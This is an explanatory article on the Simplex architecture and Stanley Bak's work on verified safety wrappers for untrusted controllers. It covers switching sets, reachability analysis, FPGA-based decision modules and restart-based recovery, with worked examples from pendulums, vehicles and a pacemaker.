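# Stanley Bak's work on the Simplex architecture and sandboxed controllers

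## The problem and the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a way to control a physical machine with software that nobody has proved correct. A capable but unverified program normally controls the machine, and a much simpler, verified program can take over. A small trusted component chooses between the two in every control cycle. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the idea in the first half of the 1990s. Stanley Bak began working on it as a graduate student at the University of Illinois and, with Sha, Marco Caccamo, Sayan Mitra and others, turned it into a method for building verified safety wrappers around untrusted controllers.

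Cyber-physical systems, such as vehicles, pacemakers and aircraft, use software to control a physical process, which engineers call the plant. A late command to the plant can do as much harm as a wrong one. In *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems*, Bak (2013) gives the example of the F-16, an inherently unstable aircraft whose control system has to make adjustments dozens of times a second to keep it stable.

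### Why engineers cannot verify everything

Strictly speaking, verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets its specification in every case it could encounter. Testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha measures a program's logical complexity by the number of states that a verifier must check. Combining modules multiplies their states, so two modules with a thousand states each can form a million combinations.

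Controller software is hard to verify partly because of its size. *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) also cites outsourced development, cost and software written without formal models. A manufacturer that buys a controller from a supplier may never see the source code. If the programmers worked without a mathematical model of the controller and the plant, someone has to build one before anything can be proved, and that model may be too large for the proof tools.

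The software beneath the controller can also cause failures. Even a modest embedded controller often runs on a multitasking operating system, alongside networking code and open-source libraries. A flawless control program still fails if the operating system runs it too late or lets another program overwrite its memory. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that a formally verified fault-tolerance scheme at the application level remains exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor. Neural-network controllers make the timing problem worse because the software and accelerators they usually run on optimise average speed and let individual response times vary widely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

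Some components cannot be verified at all. Sha gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a surgical patient push a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. Airliners have a milder version of the problem. The autopilot is certified to Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B, but it follows commands from a flight guidance system so complex that manufacturers can certify it only to Level C.

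### Using simplicity to control complexity

The early work on Simplex had a commercial motive. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories and armed forces to be able to replace control software while it was running. They describe a plant whose researchers had found a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut down the whole process.

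Redundant computers were the standard protection at the time, with several copies of a program voting on each output. But the copies share design errors, and voting makes upgrades awkward. The other copies outvote an improvement made to a minority, while a bug in the majority brings the system down. Sha and colleagues proposed analytic redundancy instead, which allows two components to produce different outputs so long as both satisfy the same stated requirements. For example, an oxygen mask is analytically redundant to a pressurised cabin because both keep passengers alive, although the mask is worse in other respects.

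Sha (2001), in the *IEEE Software* article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gave the idea its slogan and took on the common belief that diverse versions of a program make a system robust. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which draws on Sha's slides, sets out the argument as a small model. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite. A reliability function that fits these postulates is

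R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failure, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Take a program that runs for ten years on average before it fails, when the whole budget goes into it. Its chance of surviving fifteen years is about 22 per cent. Split the same budget among three equally complex versions that vote, and the chance drops below a tenth of one per cent. Split it evenly between the original program and a backup one-tenth as complex, either of which can keep the system going, and the chance rises to about 75 per cent. The formula is an assumption chosen to match the postulates, with no failure data behind it, and the sum presumes independent failures and a perfect switch between the programs. Still, the ranking makes the point: the backup helps because it is simple, and a second complicated program would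 have used up the money.

Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified BubbleSort, a slow and simple algorithm, and also has a much faster program, ComplexFastSort, that nobody can verify. To use ComplexFastSort safely, the programmer runs each program in its own virtual machine, so that a crash in one cannot damage the other. ComplexFastSort can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. Without that restriction, a faulty program could return a sorted list of the wrong items. When ComplexFastSort finishes, the verified object checks in one pass that the items are in order, which takes far less work than sorting them. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out before ComplexFastSort finishes, BubbleSort sorts the list instead.

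The output is then correct whatever ComplexFastSort does, and would be correct even if a person did the sorting by hand. The running time is also bounded, because in the worst case the program waits for the timer to expire or the check to fail, then runs BubbleSort.

### Why a moving plant is harder

The sorting scheme relies on a sorted list being easy to recognise and on a bad list doing no harm while it sits in memory waiting for the check. Control engineers have neither advantage. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, and a bad command has physical effects as soon as it reaches the plant.

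Because there is no test of whether a command is correct, Sha judges the state that the command would lead to. The system rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other. The acceptable states must exclude some in which no accident has happened yet.

A car that approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/2b, or 10 metres, to stop. Suppose its software checks ten times a second whether the next position is clear of the wall. At 8 metres, the next position is 7 metres away, so the check passes. It keeps passing for several more cycles, even though the crash became unavoidable once the car was less than 10 metres from the wall. The car was then in an unrecoverable state, from which the safety controller may fail to prevent a safety violation. The 1995 report defined the safety margin as a distance, using the edge of a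 cliff as its example. That works well enough for someone standing near a cliff, but a vehicle's margin must also account for its speed.

The safety controller must take over before the plant reaches an unrecoverable state, because the complex controller may misbehave for a full cycle before the system can correct it. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, a tenth of a second of misbehaviour moves the last safe point for the takeover back from 10 metres to about 11.6. The states in which control must change hands form the switching set. A set that is too small risks an accident, while one that is too large causes conservatism, meaning that the safety controller takes over unnecessarily and the machine loses the complex controller's better performance. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), which Bak co-wrote, treats safety and low conservatism as the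 two requirements on the switching logic. Much of Bak's research went into calculating the set well.

### One control cycle

A Simplex system has three components. The complex controller, called the advanced controller in later papers, is the capable, unverified program that normally runs the plant. The safety controller, called the baseline controller in those papers, is simpler and only has to keep the plant safe. The decision module sits between the two controllers and the plant and determines which controller's command goes through.

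Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the flow of data in detail. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Sensors measure the plant, and a modelling program turns the readings into an estimate of its state, such as position and speed.
2. The complex controller and the safety controller each compute a command from that estimate.
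3. The decision module tests the estimated state. If the plant is comfortably inside the safe region, the module selects the complex controller's command. Otherwise it selects the safety controller's.
4. The selected command goes to the actuators, which act on the plant. A copy goes to the modelling program, which uses it to predict the next state.
5. The next cycle begins with fresh measurements.

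Crenshaw describes two nested stability envelopes for a pendulum balanced on a cart. The outer envelope contains the angles and positions that the pendulum can reach without falling. "Comfortably inside" means inside the smaller, restricted envelope, and the complex controller may act only while the pendulum is there. The gap between the two envelopes gives the safety controller room to keep the pendulum from falling.

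Control returns to the complex controller by the same test. Once the safety controller has brought the plant back inside the restricted envelope, the next cycle selects the complex controller's command again, without anyone having to diagnose the fault. If the fault was temporary, normal operation resumes. A persistent fault will push the plant back towards the boundary, and the safety controller will take over again. The machine may alternate like this for a long time, staying safe but doing little useful work.

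The strip can easily be too narrow, as in Crenshaw's illustrative example of a car on a walled track. The car must stay 0.5 metres from the wall, the complex controller may drive only beyond 0.75 metres, and the estimate of the car's position may be wrong by 0.25 metres. The estimation error alone can use up the whole strip, leaving no room for the distance the car covers before the safety controller takes effect. A real design has to allow for both the error and that distance.

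### What must be trusted

Designers don't have to assume anything about the complex controller. It may contain any number of bugs, or come from a supplier who discloses nothing about it. In the 1995 demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to insert bugs into the software that balanced a pendulum. They report that the bugs never made control worse.

The guarantee depends entirely on the remaining parts. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching software; the simple component always runs on time; and it works correctly under every fault the designers have agreed to consider. To achieve the first property, the 1995 design gave each subsystem its own region of memory and routed all of the complex program's outside communication through the safety unit, so that no command could bypass it. For the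 second, the designers could either count the processor time the complex program used or give the safety unit a higher priority.

Both measures depend on the operating system, so it must be trusted too. The same is true of the sensors, the actuators and the mathematical model of the plant, which engineers use to work out where the safety controller can recover. A broken actuator or a shifted load changes the plant and can make the calculated envelope wrong even when all the software runs correctly. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addressed this problem with a monitor that checks for such changes and a safety controller designed to tolerate them.

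According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a new and elaborate normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle. Confidence in the older laws comes from more than 25 years of service, which is good evidence for conditions the 747 often flew in but weaker than a proof for conditions it seldom flew in.

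### Bak's part in the work

Bak began working on Simplex well after its invention. He completed a master's thesis at Illinois, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009), and a doctorate in 2013 under Caccamo, with Sha and Mitra on the committee. According to his Stony Brook University faculty page, he worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory from 2013 to 2018, then helped run a research consultancy and taught at Georgetown University, and joined Stony Brook in 2020. He is now an associate professor there.

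By 2009 Sha and others had established the three components, the switching rule and the case for a simple backup, and had built working systems. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process, and Crenshaw lists prototypes for a pendulum, a model submarine and an F-16. Sha's group had also run a version on three computers that kept control when an attacker had full privileges on one of them.

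Bak and his colleagues worked on the assumptions that this earlier research had left to the engineer. In a design they named System-Level Simplex, they moved the safety controller and the decision module onto separate hardware so that the guarantee no longer depended on the complex controller's operating system. They also automated the choice of switching set through reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach from a given set, or all the states from which it could reach that set. In the resulting approach, which they call sandboxing, a verified wrapper takes control of the plant whenever the untrusted controller would otherwise drive it into an unsafe state. Bak's later work applied the same arrangement to neural-network controllers.

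## A pendulum and a pacemaker: putting the safety logic on separate hardware

In the early Simplex designs, the complex controller, the safety controller and the decision module were programs on one computer, so if the operating system froze, the safety controller would stop too.

In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) compare how versions of Simplex handle seven faults. The single-computer version copes with three, in which the complex controller sends no command, sends the maximum voltage or sends its commands late. It fails on the other four, in which a task uses more processor time than planned, a task holds on to a shared resource such as the serial port, the operating system freezes, or the computer reboots.

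### Moving the trusted parts to their own chip

Bak and colleagues closed this gap in 2009 with System-Level Simplex. They left the complex controller on an ordinary microprocessor and moved the safety controller and the decision module to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. Safety logic built as a circuit doesn't rely on an operating system that could crash, and it doesn't share a processor with other programs. The plant can therefore stay safe even if the main microprocessor fails.

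Bak and colleagues call the result fail-operational, meaning the system keeps controlling the plant after a fault. Many machines can simply switch off when something goes wrong, but without control a balanced pendulum would fall over, and a patient who depends on a pacemaker might die.

Moving the safety logic to hardware adds a risk, because a mistake in turning it into a circuit would damage the one part of the system that has to be right. Bak and colleagues therefore automated much of the work. Their process constructs a description of the system in AADL, a language for listing hardware and software components and their connections, checks that description, and then generates code in VHDL, a language that defines circuits. In his master's thesis, which included a case study with John Deere, Bak also used model checking, a technique that searches every state a model can enter, to help create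 and verify the decision logic before generating the VHDL.

### What the two case studies tested

Bak and colleagues injected faults into the pendulum's software controller and operating system, and the design withstood both kinds. The operating-system faults matter more because a single-computer Simplex has no defence against them. The argument that the design would also withstand other faults depends on the separate hardware. A fault on the main computer can affect the plant only through the commands that computer sends, and the decision module checks those commands.

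In the pacemaker study, the plant is the patient's heart. A pacemaker must stimulate the heart when it fails to beat by itself, without driving it too fast. Bak and colleagues applied System-Level Simplex to a pacemaker design and compared its safety guarantees, that is, which failures it is sure to survive, with those of a previous-generation pacemaker. This is a different kind of evidence from the pendulum tests, and it does not show how patients would fare.

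### Following a command through the hardware

Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) built a later pendulum prototype for *S3A* (Secure System Simplex Architecture), which aims to protect a plant after malicious software has taken over its main computer. Simplex suits this purpose because its safety does not depend on the complex controller working correctly.

The team used a Quanser IP01 laboratory pendulum. The complex controller ran under Linux on a desktop computer, while the safety controller and the decision module ran on a Xilinx ML505 FPGA board. The control program ran once every 20 milliseconds.

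In each cycle, two sensors measure the angle of the rod and the position of the cart. The readings pass through a small microcontroller and a serial cable to the FPGA, which stores one copy for the complex controller to read over the computer's internal bus and another for the safety controller and the decision module. The complex controller computes a motor command and writes it into shared memory on the FPGA, while the safety controller computes its own. The decision module uses both commands and the pendulum's state to select which command the FPGA sends to the motor.

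Quanser's standard version of the pendulum connects the sensors and the motor to the computer, so the team had to reroute them through the FPGA to keep any command from bypassing the decision module. For the same reason, Mohan and colleagues say that their architecture cannot protect an existing machine that has no place to insert a decision module between controller and plant.

### Monitoring the controller's timing

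The decision module in earlier versions of Simplex monitored only the plant. In S3A it also monitors how long the complex controller takes to run. Simple control code does nearly the same work each time it runs, so its running time hardly varies, and extra software on the computer would disturb it. Over 100,000 runs, most took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a range of 1,590 cycles, or about 0.6 microseconds.

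The computer sends the FPGA short messages when the control program starts, when it ends, and while it is idle. A circuit on the FPGA measures the time between messages, and the safety controller takes over if a gap is too long or too short. To allow for delays on the bus, the FPGA accepts running times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. When the team added harmless arithmetic to the control program to imitate an intrusion, even the smallest addition moved the running time outside its normal range.

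The timing check raises the alarm within 5.7 microseconds. The decision module, monitoring only the pendulum, needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect a hostile controller. (The paper's table of results lists 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 a second take 100.) The pendulum's safety does not depend on the early warning, because the decision module would still block dangerous commands from an intruder that evaded the timing check.

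In the laboratory, the team helped keep the band narrow by disabling interrupts while the control program ran, giving the program its own processor core and switching off the neighbouring core, which shared its cache. Even then, a few runs took far longer than the rest because other devices were using the bus. On a working machine, delays like these could cause needless takeovers, so Mohan and colleagues recommend hardware with more predictable timing. Timing would also vary more for a control program with many branches. They suggest that such a program could report each branch it takes to the FPGA, adding about 50 nanoseconds per message.

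Neither check covers a hazard that the designers never listed. If nobody wrote a rule about motor speed, for example, the decision module would pass a command that runs a motor fast enough to wreck it.

### The price of a second processor

A separate board costs money, but a spare core on the main processor is a poor substitute. Jagtap and colleagues point out that the cores of most commercial chips share a lot of hardware. A fault in a core with the highest privileges can upset the power and clock settings of the whole chip, so full isolation takes two boards. Isolation is also a concern in recent systems with neural-network controllers, such as the one in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*.

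The expense matters most for cheap products. Abad (2019), in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a smart thermostat that lets a baby's room get dangerously cold. He writes that testing and verification could take up to 40 per cent of the production cost in traditional safety-critical projects. A thermostat maker has neither that budget nor the time, since customers expect new features every year.

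The second processor can also fail. In S3A every command to the motor passes through the FPGA, so a dead FPGA would leave the pendulum with no controller. Mohan and colleagues accept that the FPGA has to be correct, but argue that this is easier to achieve than a correct main computer, because the FPGA only has to keep the plant safe and can stay the same while engineers upgrade the complex controller. They propose either preventing the FPGA from being reconfigured during operation or using a chip whose circuits are permanently fixed. These measures guard against design errors and tampering, but the chip could still burn out.

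### Restarting a single processor

Caccamo's group looked for a way to manage with one processor and settled on restarting the computer, the usual fix when one freezes. But the plant keeps moving while the computer boots.

Abad, Mancuso and colleagues, including Bak, published the first version in 2016 in *Reset-based recovery for real-time cyber-physical systems with temporal safety constraints*. It restarted only the complex controller's side while a second processor, dedicated to safety, kept control of the plant. They worked out conditions under which the plant stays safe despite such restarts and tried the method on a small remote-controlled helicopter. In 2017 the group removed the extra hardware for plants that obey linear equations, in *Application and System-level Software Fault Tolerance Through Full System Restarts*. Jagtap and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear plants.

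Their design relies on a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that restarts the computer unless the software resets the countdown in time. Near the end of each control cycle, a small verified program checks that the safety controller and the decision module have both run. If they have, it sends the selected command to the actuators and resets the watchdog. If either has not run, the watchdog expires, and the computer reloads all its software from read-only storage.

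During the restart nobody is steering. The actuators hold the last command they received, and the plant has to remain safe under that one command until the computer is back. Let c be the length of a control cycle, r the restart time and S the set of safe states. The engineers look for a smaller set I, inside S, from which the safety controller can always find a constant command that meets three conditions:

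- the plant is in I after time c, in case the cycle ends normally;
- the plant is in I after time c + r, in case the computer has to restart;
- the plant never leaves S in the meantime.

The decision module applies the same test to the complex controller's commands, so every command that reaches the plant is safe even if the computer crashes immediately afterwards. In the prototype, c was 50 milliseconds and r was at most 250, so the plant had to tolerate an unchanging command for 300 milliseconds. The board originally took seconds to boot, so the team had to rewrite its start-up sequence to get below 250 milliseconds.

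A longer restart makes I smaller. For some combinations of plant and computer, I is empty, so no safety controller of this kind exists. An aircraft as unstable as the F-16 is probably a poor candidate. Even for a suitable plant, saving hardware makes control more conservative. Jagtap and colleagues tested a laboratory helicopter that can tilt and turn on a stand. To keep it safe between measurements, they cut the permitted pitch rate at each measurement to about one-eighteenth of its original limit, and the decision module has to keep the helicopter within these tighter limits.

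The team tested all seven faults on a real processor, which controlled the helicopter and a simulated pendulum. Both plants stayed safe. Handling the three faults in the complex controller required no restart, while the other four, which a single-computer Simplex cannot tolerate, each triggered one.

Another design from the group, described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), requires less of the plant but more of the processor. It restarts the computer and reruns the interrupted safety programs before their deadlines, so the plant receives its commands on time. The safety controller runs first in each cycle and leaves its command ready for the actuators, so a safe command is already in place if a fault stops the later programs. The decision module runs last and replaces that command with the complex controller's only if doing so is safe.

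This works only if the processor has enough time to spare. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three programs. The first needs 1 unit of time in every 3, the second 2 in every 8 and the third 4 in every 22. All three normally meet their deadlines. But if the computer restarts just before time 10, when all three are unfinished, the third program completes only 3 of its 4 units by its deadline at time 22, even if the restart itself takes no time. The designers would have to give the processor less work or buy a faster one.

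Both single-processor designs assume that a fault can stop the safety controller but never make it produce a wrong command. A fault that corrupted the safety controller's memory could break that assumption, and Abad warns that such assumptions may not hold under attack. After a restart, the computer must also run long enough for the safety controller to do its job before the next fault. Jagtap and colleagues also assume that the hardware is reliable, so their design answers the objection about cost but doesn't protect against a broken processor, whereas System-Level Simplex survives the loss of the main processor.

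Jagtap and colleagues were working on a staged start-up for multicore chips to shorten the time the plant spends without a controller. One core would boot first, with just enough software to run the safety controller, which would control the plant while the operating system loaded on the other cores.

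## Off-road vehicles: calculating when the safety controller must take over

Separate hardware keeps the decision module running, but the module must still switch to the safety controller early enough to keep the system safe, and not so early that the complex controller is rarely used. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a Simplex system to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The pupil would never get to drive if the instructor kept the car safe by always holding the wheel.

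In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) say that designing a safe system is easy and that the challenge is avoiding conservatism. They say the best switching rule predicts the plant's next state under the complex controller's current command and checks whether the safety controller could recover from there. This check is the hard part because recovery means staying safe for as long as the machine runs.

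### An ellipsoid of safe states

Early Simplex designers relied on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as the plant settles, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, the state x is a list of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the rod's angle and angular velocity, all measured from the balanced position. The function is

V(x) = xᵀPx

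where P is a matrix of weights that makes V zero at the balanced position and positive everywhere else. The states with V(x) below 1 form an ellipsoid around that position.

The designers start from a linear model of the plant, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the rate of change of the state, u is the command, and A and B are known matrices. They then look for a safety controller u = Kx and a matrix P that together meet two conditions. V must keep falling while the safety controller is in control, and every state in the ellipsoid must be within the plant's limits, such as the length of the track and the voltage of the motor. These conditions can be written as linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation software can solve to find the largest ellipsoid that satisfies them.

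If the pendulum is inside the ellipsoid when the safety controller takes over, V can only fall, so the pendulum never leaves the ellipsoid or breaks a limit. The decision module only has to compute V and compare it with a threshold. Danbing Seto and Sha analysed a pendulum this way in 1999, and Seto and two co-authors later used the same mathematics to design a safety controller for landing an F-16 automatically.

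The ellipsoid usually leaves out many states from which the safety controller could recover. It excludes any state in which the controller would command more voltage than the motor can supply, although full voltage might still be enough to recover the pendulum. Its shape also leaves out a larger share of the space as the number of variables grows. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a four-dimensional ball fills only 31 per cent of its box, and a ten-dimensional one about a quarter of 1 per cent. The designers must also keep a buffer inside the ellipsoid's edge, wide enough for the worst command that the complex controller could send during one control cycle.

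The method also requires a plant that is linear or can be approximated well enough as linear. Many machines are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with abrupt mode changes, such as gear shifts. Engineers have no general way to find a Lyapunov function for these systems.

Engineers could instead simulate the safety controller from each point on a grid of possible states and record which points are recoverable, but this takes too long when the plant has many variables. Bak and colleagues calculate the time for a plant with 11. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10²² points, and at a millionth of a second per simulation the job would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable, which for an angle means steps of about 20 degrees. The real plant will nearly always be between grid points, in states that were never simulated. The results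 also take up a lot of memory on the vehicle, although Bak's master's thesis had suggested replacing a large lookup table with linear bounds.

### The John Deere vehicle

An off-road vehicle can roll over if it turns too sharply for its speed. Neither the speed nor the steering angle can change instantly, so a rollover may be unavoidable while all the wheels are still on the ground. Bak, Greer and Mitra worked with John Deere on a decision module for such a vehicle. *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions* (2010) replaces the search for a Lyapunov function with an automatic method.

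They began with a discrete abstraction, which replaces the infinitely many states of a continuous system with a finite number of cells. One cell might contain every state with a speed between 4 and 5 metres per second and a steering angle between 10 and 12 degrees. The abstraction allows a move from one cell to another whenever some real state in the first could lead to a state in the second. A model checker can then follow every possible sequence of moves. If the vehicle could roll over from some cell even with the safety controller in charge, the decision module must keep the vehicle out of that cell.

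The cells leave no gaps between them, unlike a grid of simulations. The abstraction may contain paths that the real vehicle can't follow, since it can join moves that start from different states in a cell into a single path. These extra paths can make the module switch early but never late. Bak and colleagues verified that the finished decision module is correct and timely. Their proof covers a model of the vehicle, so it does not show how often the module would interrupt a driver or an autopilot in the field.

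### The switching set

A year later, *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* gave a general formula for the states in which the decision module must switch. The formula has four ingredients:

- U is the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the vehicle has rolled over or hit something.
- SC is the safety controller.
- CC′ stands in for the complex controller and may send any command that the actuators can carry out.
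- δ is the decision interval, the longest time between two decisions.

BackReach(U, SC) is the set of all states from which the plant could enter U while the safety controller is in charge. These are the unrecoverable states. Adding a time limit and changing the controller gives the switching set:

BackReach≤δ(BackReach(U, SC), CC′)

It contains every state from which some sequence of commands could bring the plant into an unrecoverable state within δ.

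The proof of safety considers one decision at a time. If the decision module finds the plant outside the switching set, the plant cannot become unrecoverable before the next check, whatever the complex controller does. At that check, the complex controller may continue if the plant is still outside the set. Otherwise, the plant is inside the set but still recoverable, and the safety controller takes over in time. The proof requires a recoverable starting state but no information about the complex controller, because CC′ already includes everything that controller could do.

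For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second must stay below x = 100 metres. It can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, so the safety controller can stop it in time if it takes over at any point up to x = 60.

Now let δ be half a second. In the worst case the complex controller accelerates at full power immediately after a check:

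1. In half a second the vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 5 × 0.5², or 10.625 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 22.5 metres per second.
3. From that speed it needs 22.5²/10, or 50.625 metres, to stop.

These distances total 61.25 metres, so at 20 metres per second control must switch beyond x = 38.75. The complex controller loses 21.25 metres of road because the checks are half a second apart. It would lose only about 4 metres with ten checks a second, while with one check a second the vehicle would have to switch beyond x = 15. More frequent checks therefore reduce conservatism, as long as the processor can keep up.

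### Calculating the set with boxes

For a vehicle on a straight line, a few lines of algebra give the exact switching set. For most hybrid systems, no algorithm can compute such sets exactly, so reachability tools calculate an overapproximation, which contains all the right states and possibly some others. Leaving out even one of the right states could cause an accident, but including extra states is safe. If the set of unrecoverable states is too large, the decision module treats some recoverable states as unrecoverable, and if the switching set is too large, the safety controller takes over sooner than necessary.

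The sandboxing algorithm computes its overapproximation by bounding derivatives, or rates of change, over boxes of states. Suppose the same vehicle starts in a box with positions from 30 to 31 metres and speeds from 20 to 21 metres per second. Its speed can change by at most 5 metres per second every second, so after a hundredth of a second it must be between 19.95 and 21.05. To be safe, the calculation can assume speeds from 19.9 to 21.1 throughout. The position then increases by between 0.199 and 0.211 metres, so the vehicle must be between 30.199 and 31.211 metres. The new box contains every state the vehicle could have reached. Repeating the step extends the calculation further into the future. The calculation can also run backward in time, as BackReach does, by reversing the signs of the derivatives.

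The new box also contains impossible states. For example, one corner combines the farthest position with the lowest speed, but a vehicle that braked the whole way could not have travelled the farthest. Every step adds a little of this error. Smaller boxes and shorter steps give tighter bounds but take longer to compute, so engineers can choose how much computing time to spend on accuracy.

The error can grow until the answer is useless. Bak and Taylor Johnson showed this in a paper reprinted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). Their controller moves a point along a line towards a target and updates its command 200 times a second. In simulation, the point settles at the target, but the sets computed by two established reachability tools, SpaceEx and Flow*, kept growing because each update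 added some error.

Bak and Johnson addressed this by analysing a controller that updates continuously and adding a margin to its command to cover the most it could change between two real updates. If a command changes by at most 1 unit per second and the controller updates it every 0.2 seconds, a margin of 0.2 units either way is enough. The margin shrinks when the controller updates more often, whereas the tools' error had grown with the number of updates.

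### From a model to a working sandbox

Bak and colleagues built tools that generate the sandbox's source code from a model in Simulink and Stateflow, graphical programs that many engineers already use to design controllers. An engineer who has a model of the plant and the safety controller doesn't need to find a Lyapunov function or write the switching rule by hand.

The calculation can take much longer than a control cycle because the engineers run it before the machine starts. They have to run it again whenever they change the safety controller or the model of the plant, but not when they upgrade the complex controller.

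As in any Simplex design, the guarantee depends on the model of the plant. If the vehicle in the example can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on wet grass, it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and a switching set calculated for 5 no longer protects it. An engineer who is unsure about the brakes can use the weakest plausible value, or give the analysis a range of values, all of which the overapproximation will cover. Either choice again makes the safety controller take over earlier.

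### Checking recovery while the machine runs

A switching set calculated in advance can fairly be called conservative, because the calculation has to assume the worst possible command. During operation, the decision module has access to the command the complex controller has sent. If that command holds the example vehicle's speed at 20 metres per second for the next half-second, the vehicle will be 10 metres further on at the next check, with the same stopping distance, so the complex controller could safely remain in control up to x = 50 instead of 38.75. If the command is to brake as hard as possible, the limit is x = 60.

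Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha used this information in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, first published in 2014. They kept the old ellipsoid but allowed the plant to leave it. Before the decision module accepts a command that would take the plant outside, it calculates all the states the plant could enter, first under that command and then under the safety controller. It accepts the command only if the plant is certain to return to the ellipsoid without breaking any limits. Because the Lyapunov function already guarantees safety inside the ellipsoid, the calculation can stop once the plant returns, so it only has to cover a short time.

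Existing reachability tools were too cumbersome for this. When Bak and colleagues looked at the output of Flow* for a biological model with nine variables, ten steps of a thousandth of a second each took up 3 megabytes. They wrote a simpler algorithm that tracks a single box and moves its faces:

1. For each face, it estimates how far the plant could push that face outwards during the chosen time step, and marks out a thin neighbourhood of that width.
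2. It recalculates the derivative bounds over each neighbourhood. If a face that seemed to move inwards could move outwards, or if a neighbourhood needs to be twice as wide as estimated, the algorithm rebuilds it.
3. It works out how soon any face could leave its neighbourhood, advances the box by that much time and starts again.

When the algorithm has covered the required period, it halves the time step and repeats the calculation more accurately, continuing until the deadline. The early passes are crude but valid, so the decision module can accept the command as soon as any completed pass proves that the plant can recover. If none does in time, the safety controller takes over. Error in a single box grows quickly over long periods, but here the calculation only has to follow the plant until it returns to the ellipsoid.

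Bak and colleagues tested the method on a model of a pendulum whose motor has limited voltage. They divided the state space into a grid and counted the points at which each method would let the complex controller act. The new method's region was 227 per cent larger than the ellipsoid method's. Simulations indicated that the region could be at most 247 per cent larger, so the new method proved most of the possible extra region safe. The 2016 journal version describes the region more cautiously as "over twice as large".

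These figures measure volume in the state space, not how long the complex controller stays in control. A complex controller that normally keeps the pendulum close to upright would rarely enter the added region, so it would benefit much less than one that makes large movements. The result also comes from one plant with four variables.

For the journal version, the team ran the algorithm on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, small chips common in cheap devices. They describe this work as the first demonstration of real-time hybrid-systems reachability on embedded hardware.

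### How long the calculation may take

A decision module that has to finish within each control cycle needs a known limit on its running time. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (2021), Ole Lübke and Sibylle Schupp objected that the earlier online algorithms offered no such limit. They point out that those algorithms become more precise the longer they run, while many safety-critical systems require an upper bound on the worst-case execution time (WCET) of every task. The 2014 design did limit the number of steps in each pass, but an engineer cannot tell from that limit alone how many milliseconds to reserve on a particular chip.

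Lübke and Schupp also proposed a solution, showing that a single factor can set both the precision of the calculation and the maximum number of times its main loop repeats. The decision module can then choose a precision at which the calculation is certain to finish before the deadline. On an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor, the smallest worst-case bound they obtained on the running time was 32.861 milliseconds. That would fit a control cycle of 50 milliseconds but not the 20-millisecond cycle of the S3A pendulum, so a fast plant would need a quicker chip or a check that needs less computation.

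The computing overhead of reachability remains a reason to look for other methods. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites it as a drawback for real-time systems with limited resources. Some designers do more computation during operation and use no verified safety controller, while others do more of the work in advance. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes the recoverable region with a barrier certificate, a function similar to a Lyapunov function that proves the plant cannot cross a boundary. At each check, the decision module only has to determine whether the complex controller could take the plant across that boundary before the next one. The method takes less computation than exploring the state space and may be less conservative. Its developers applied it to a water-tank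 pump and to a car that has to obey stop signs.

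## Aircraft, robots and rovers: Simplex for neural-network controllers

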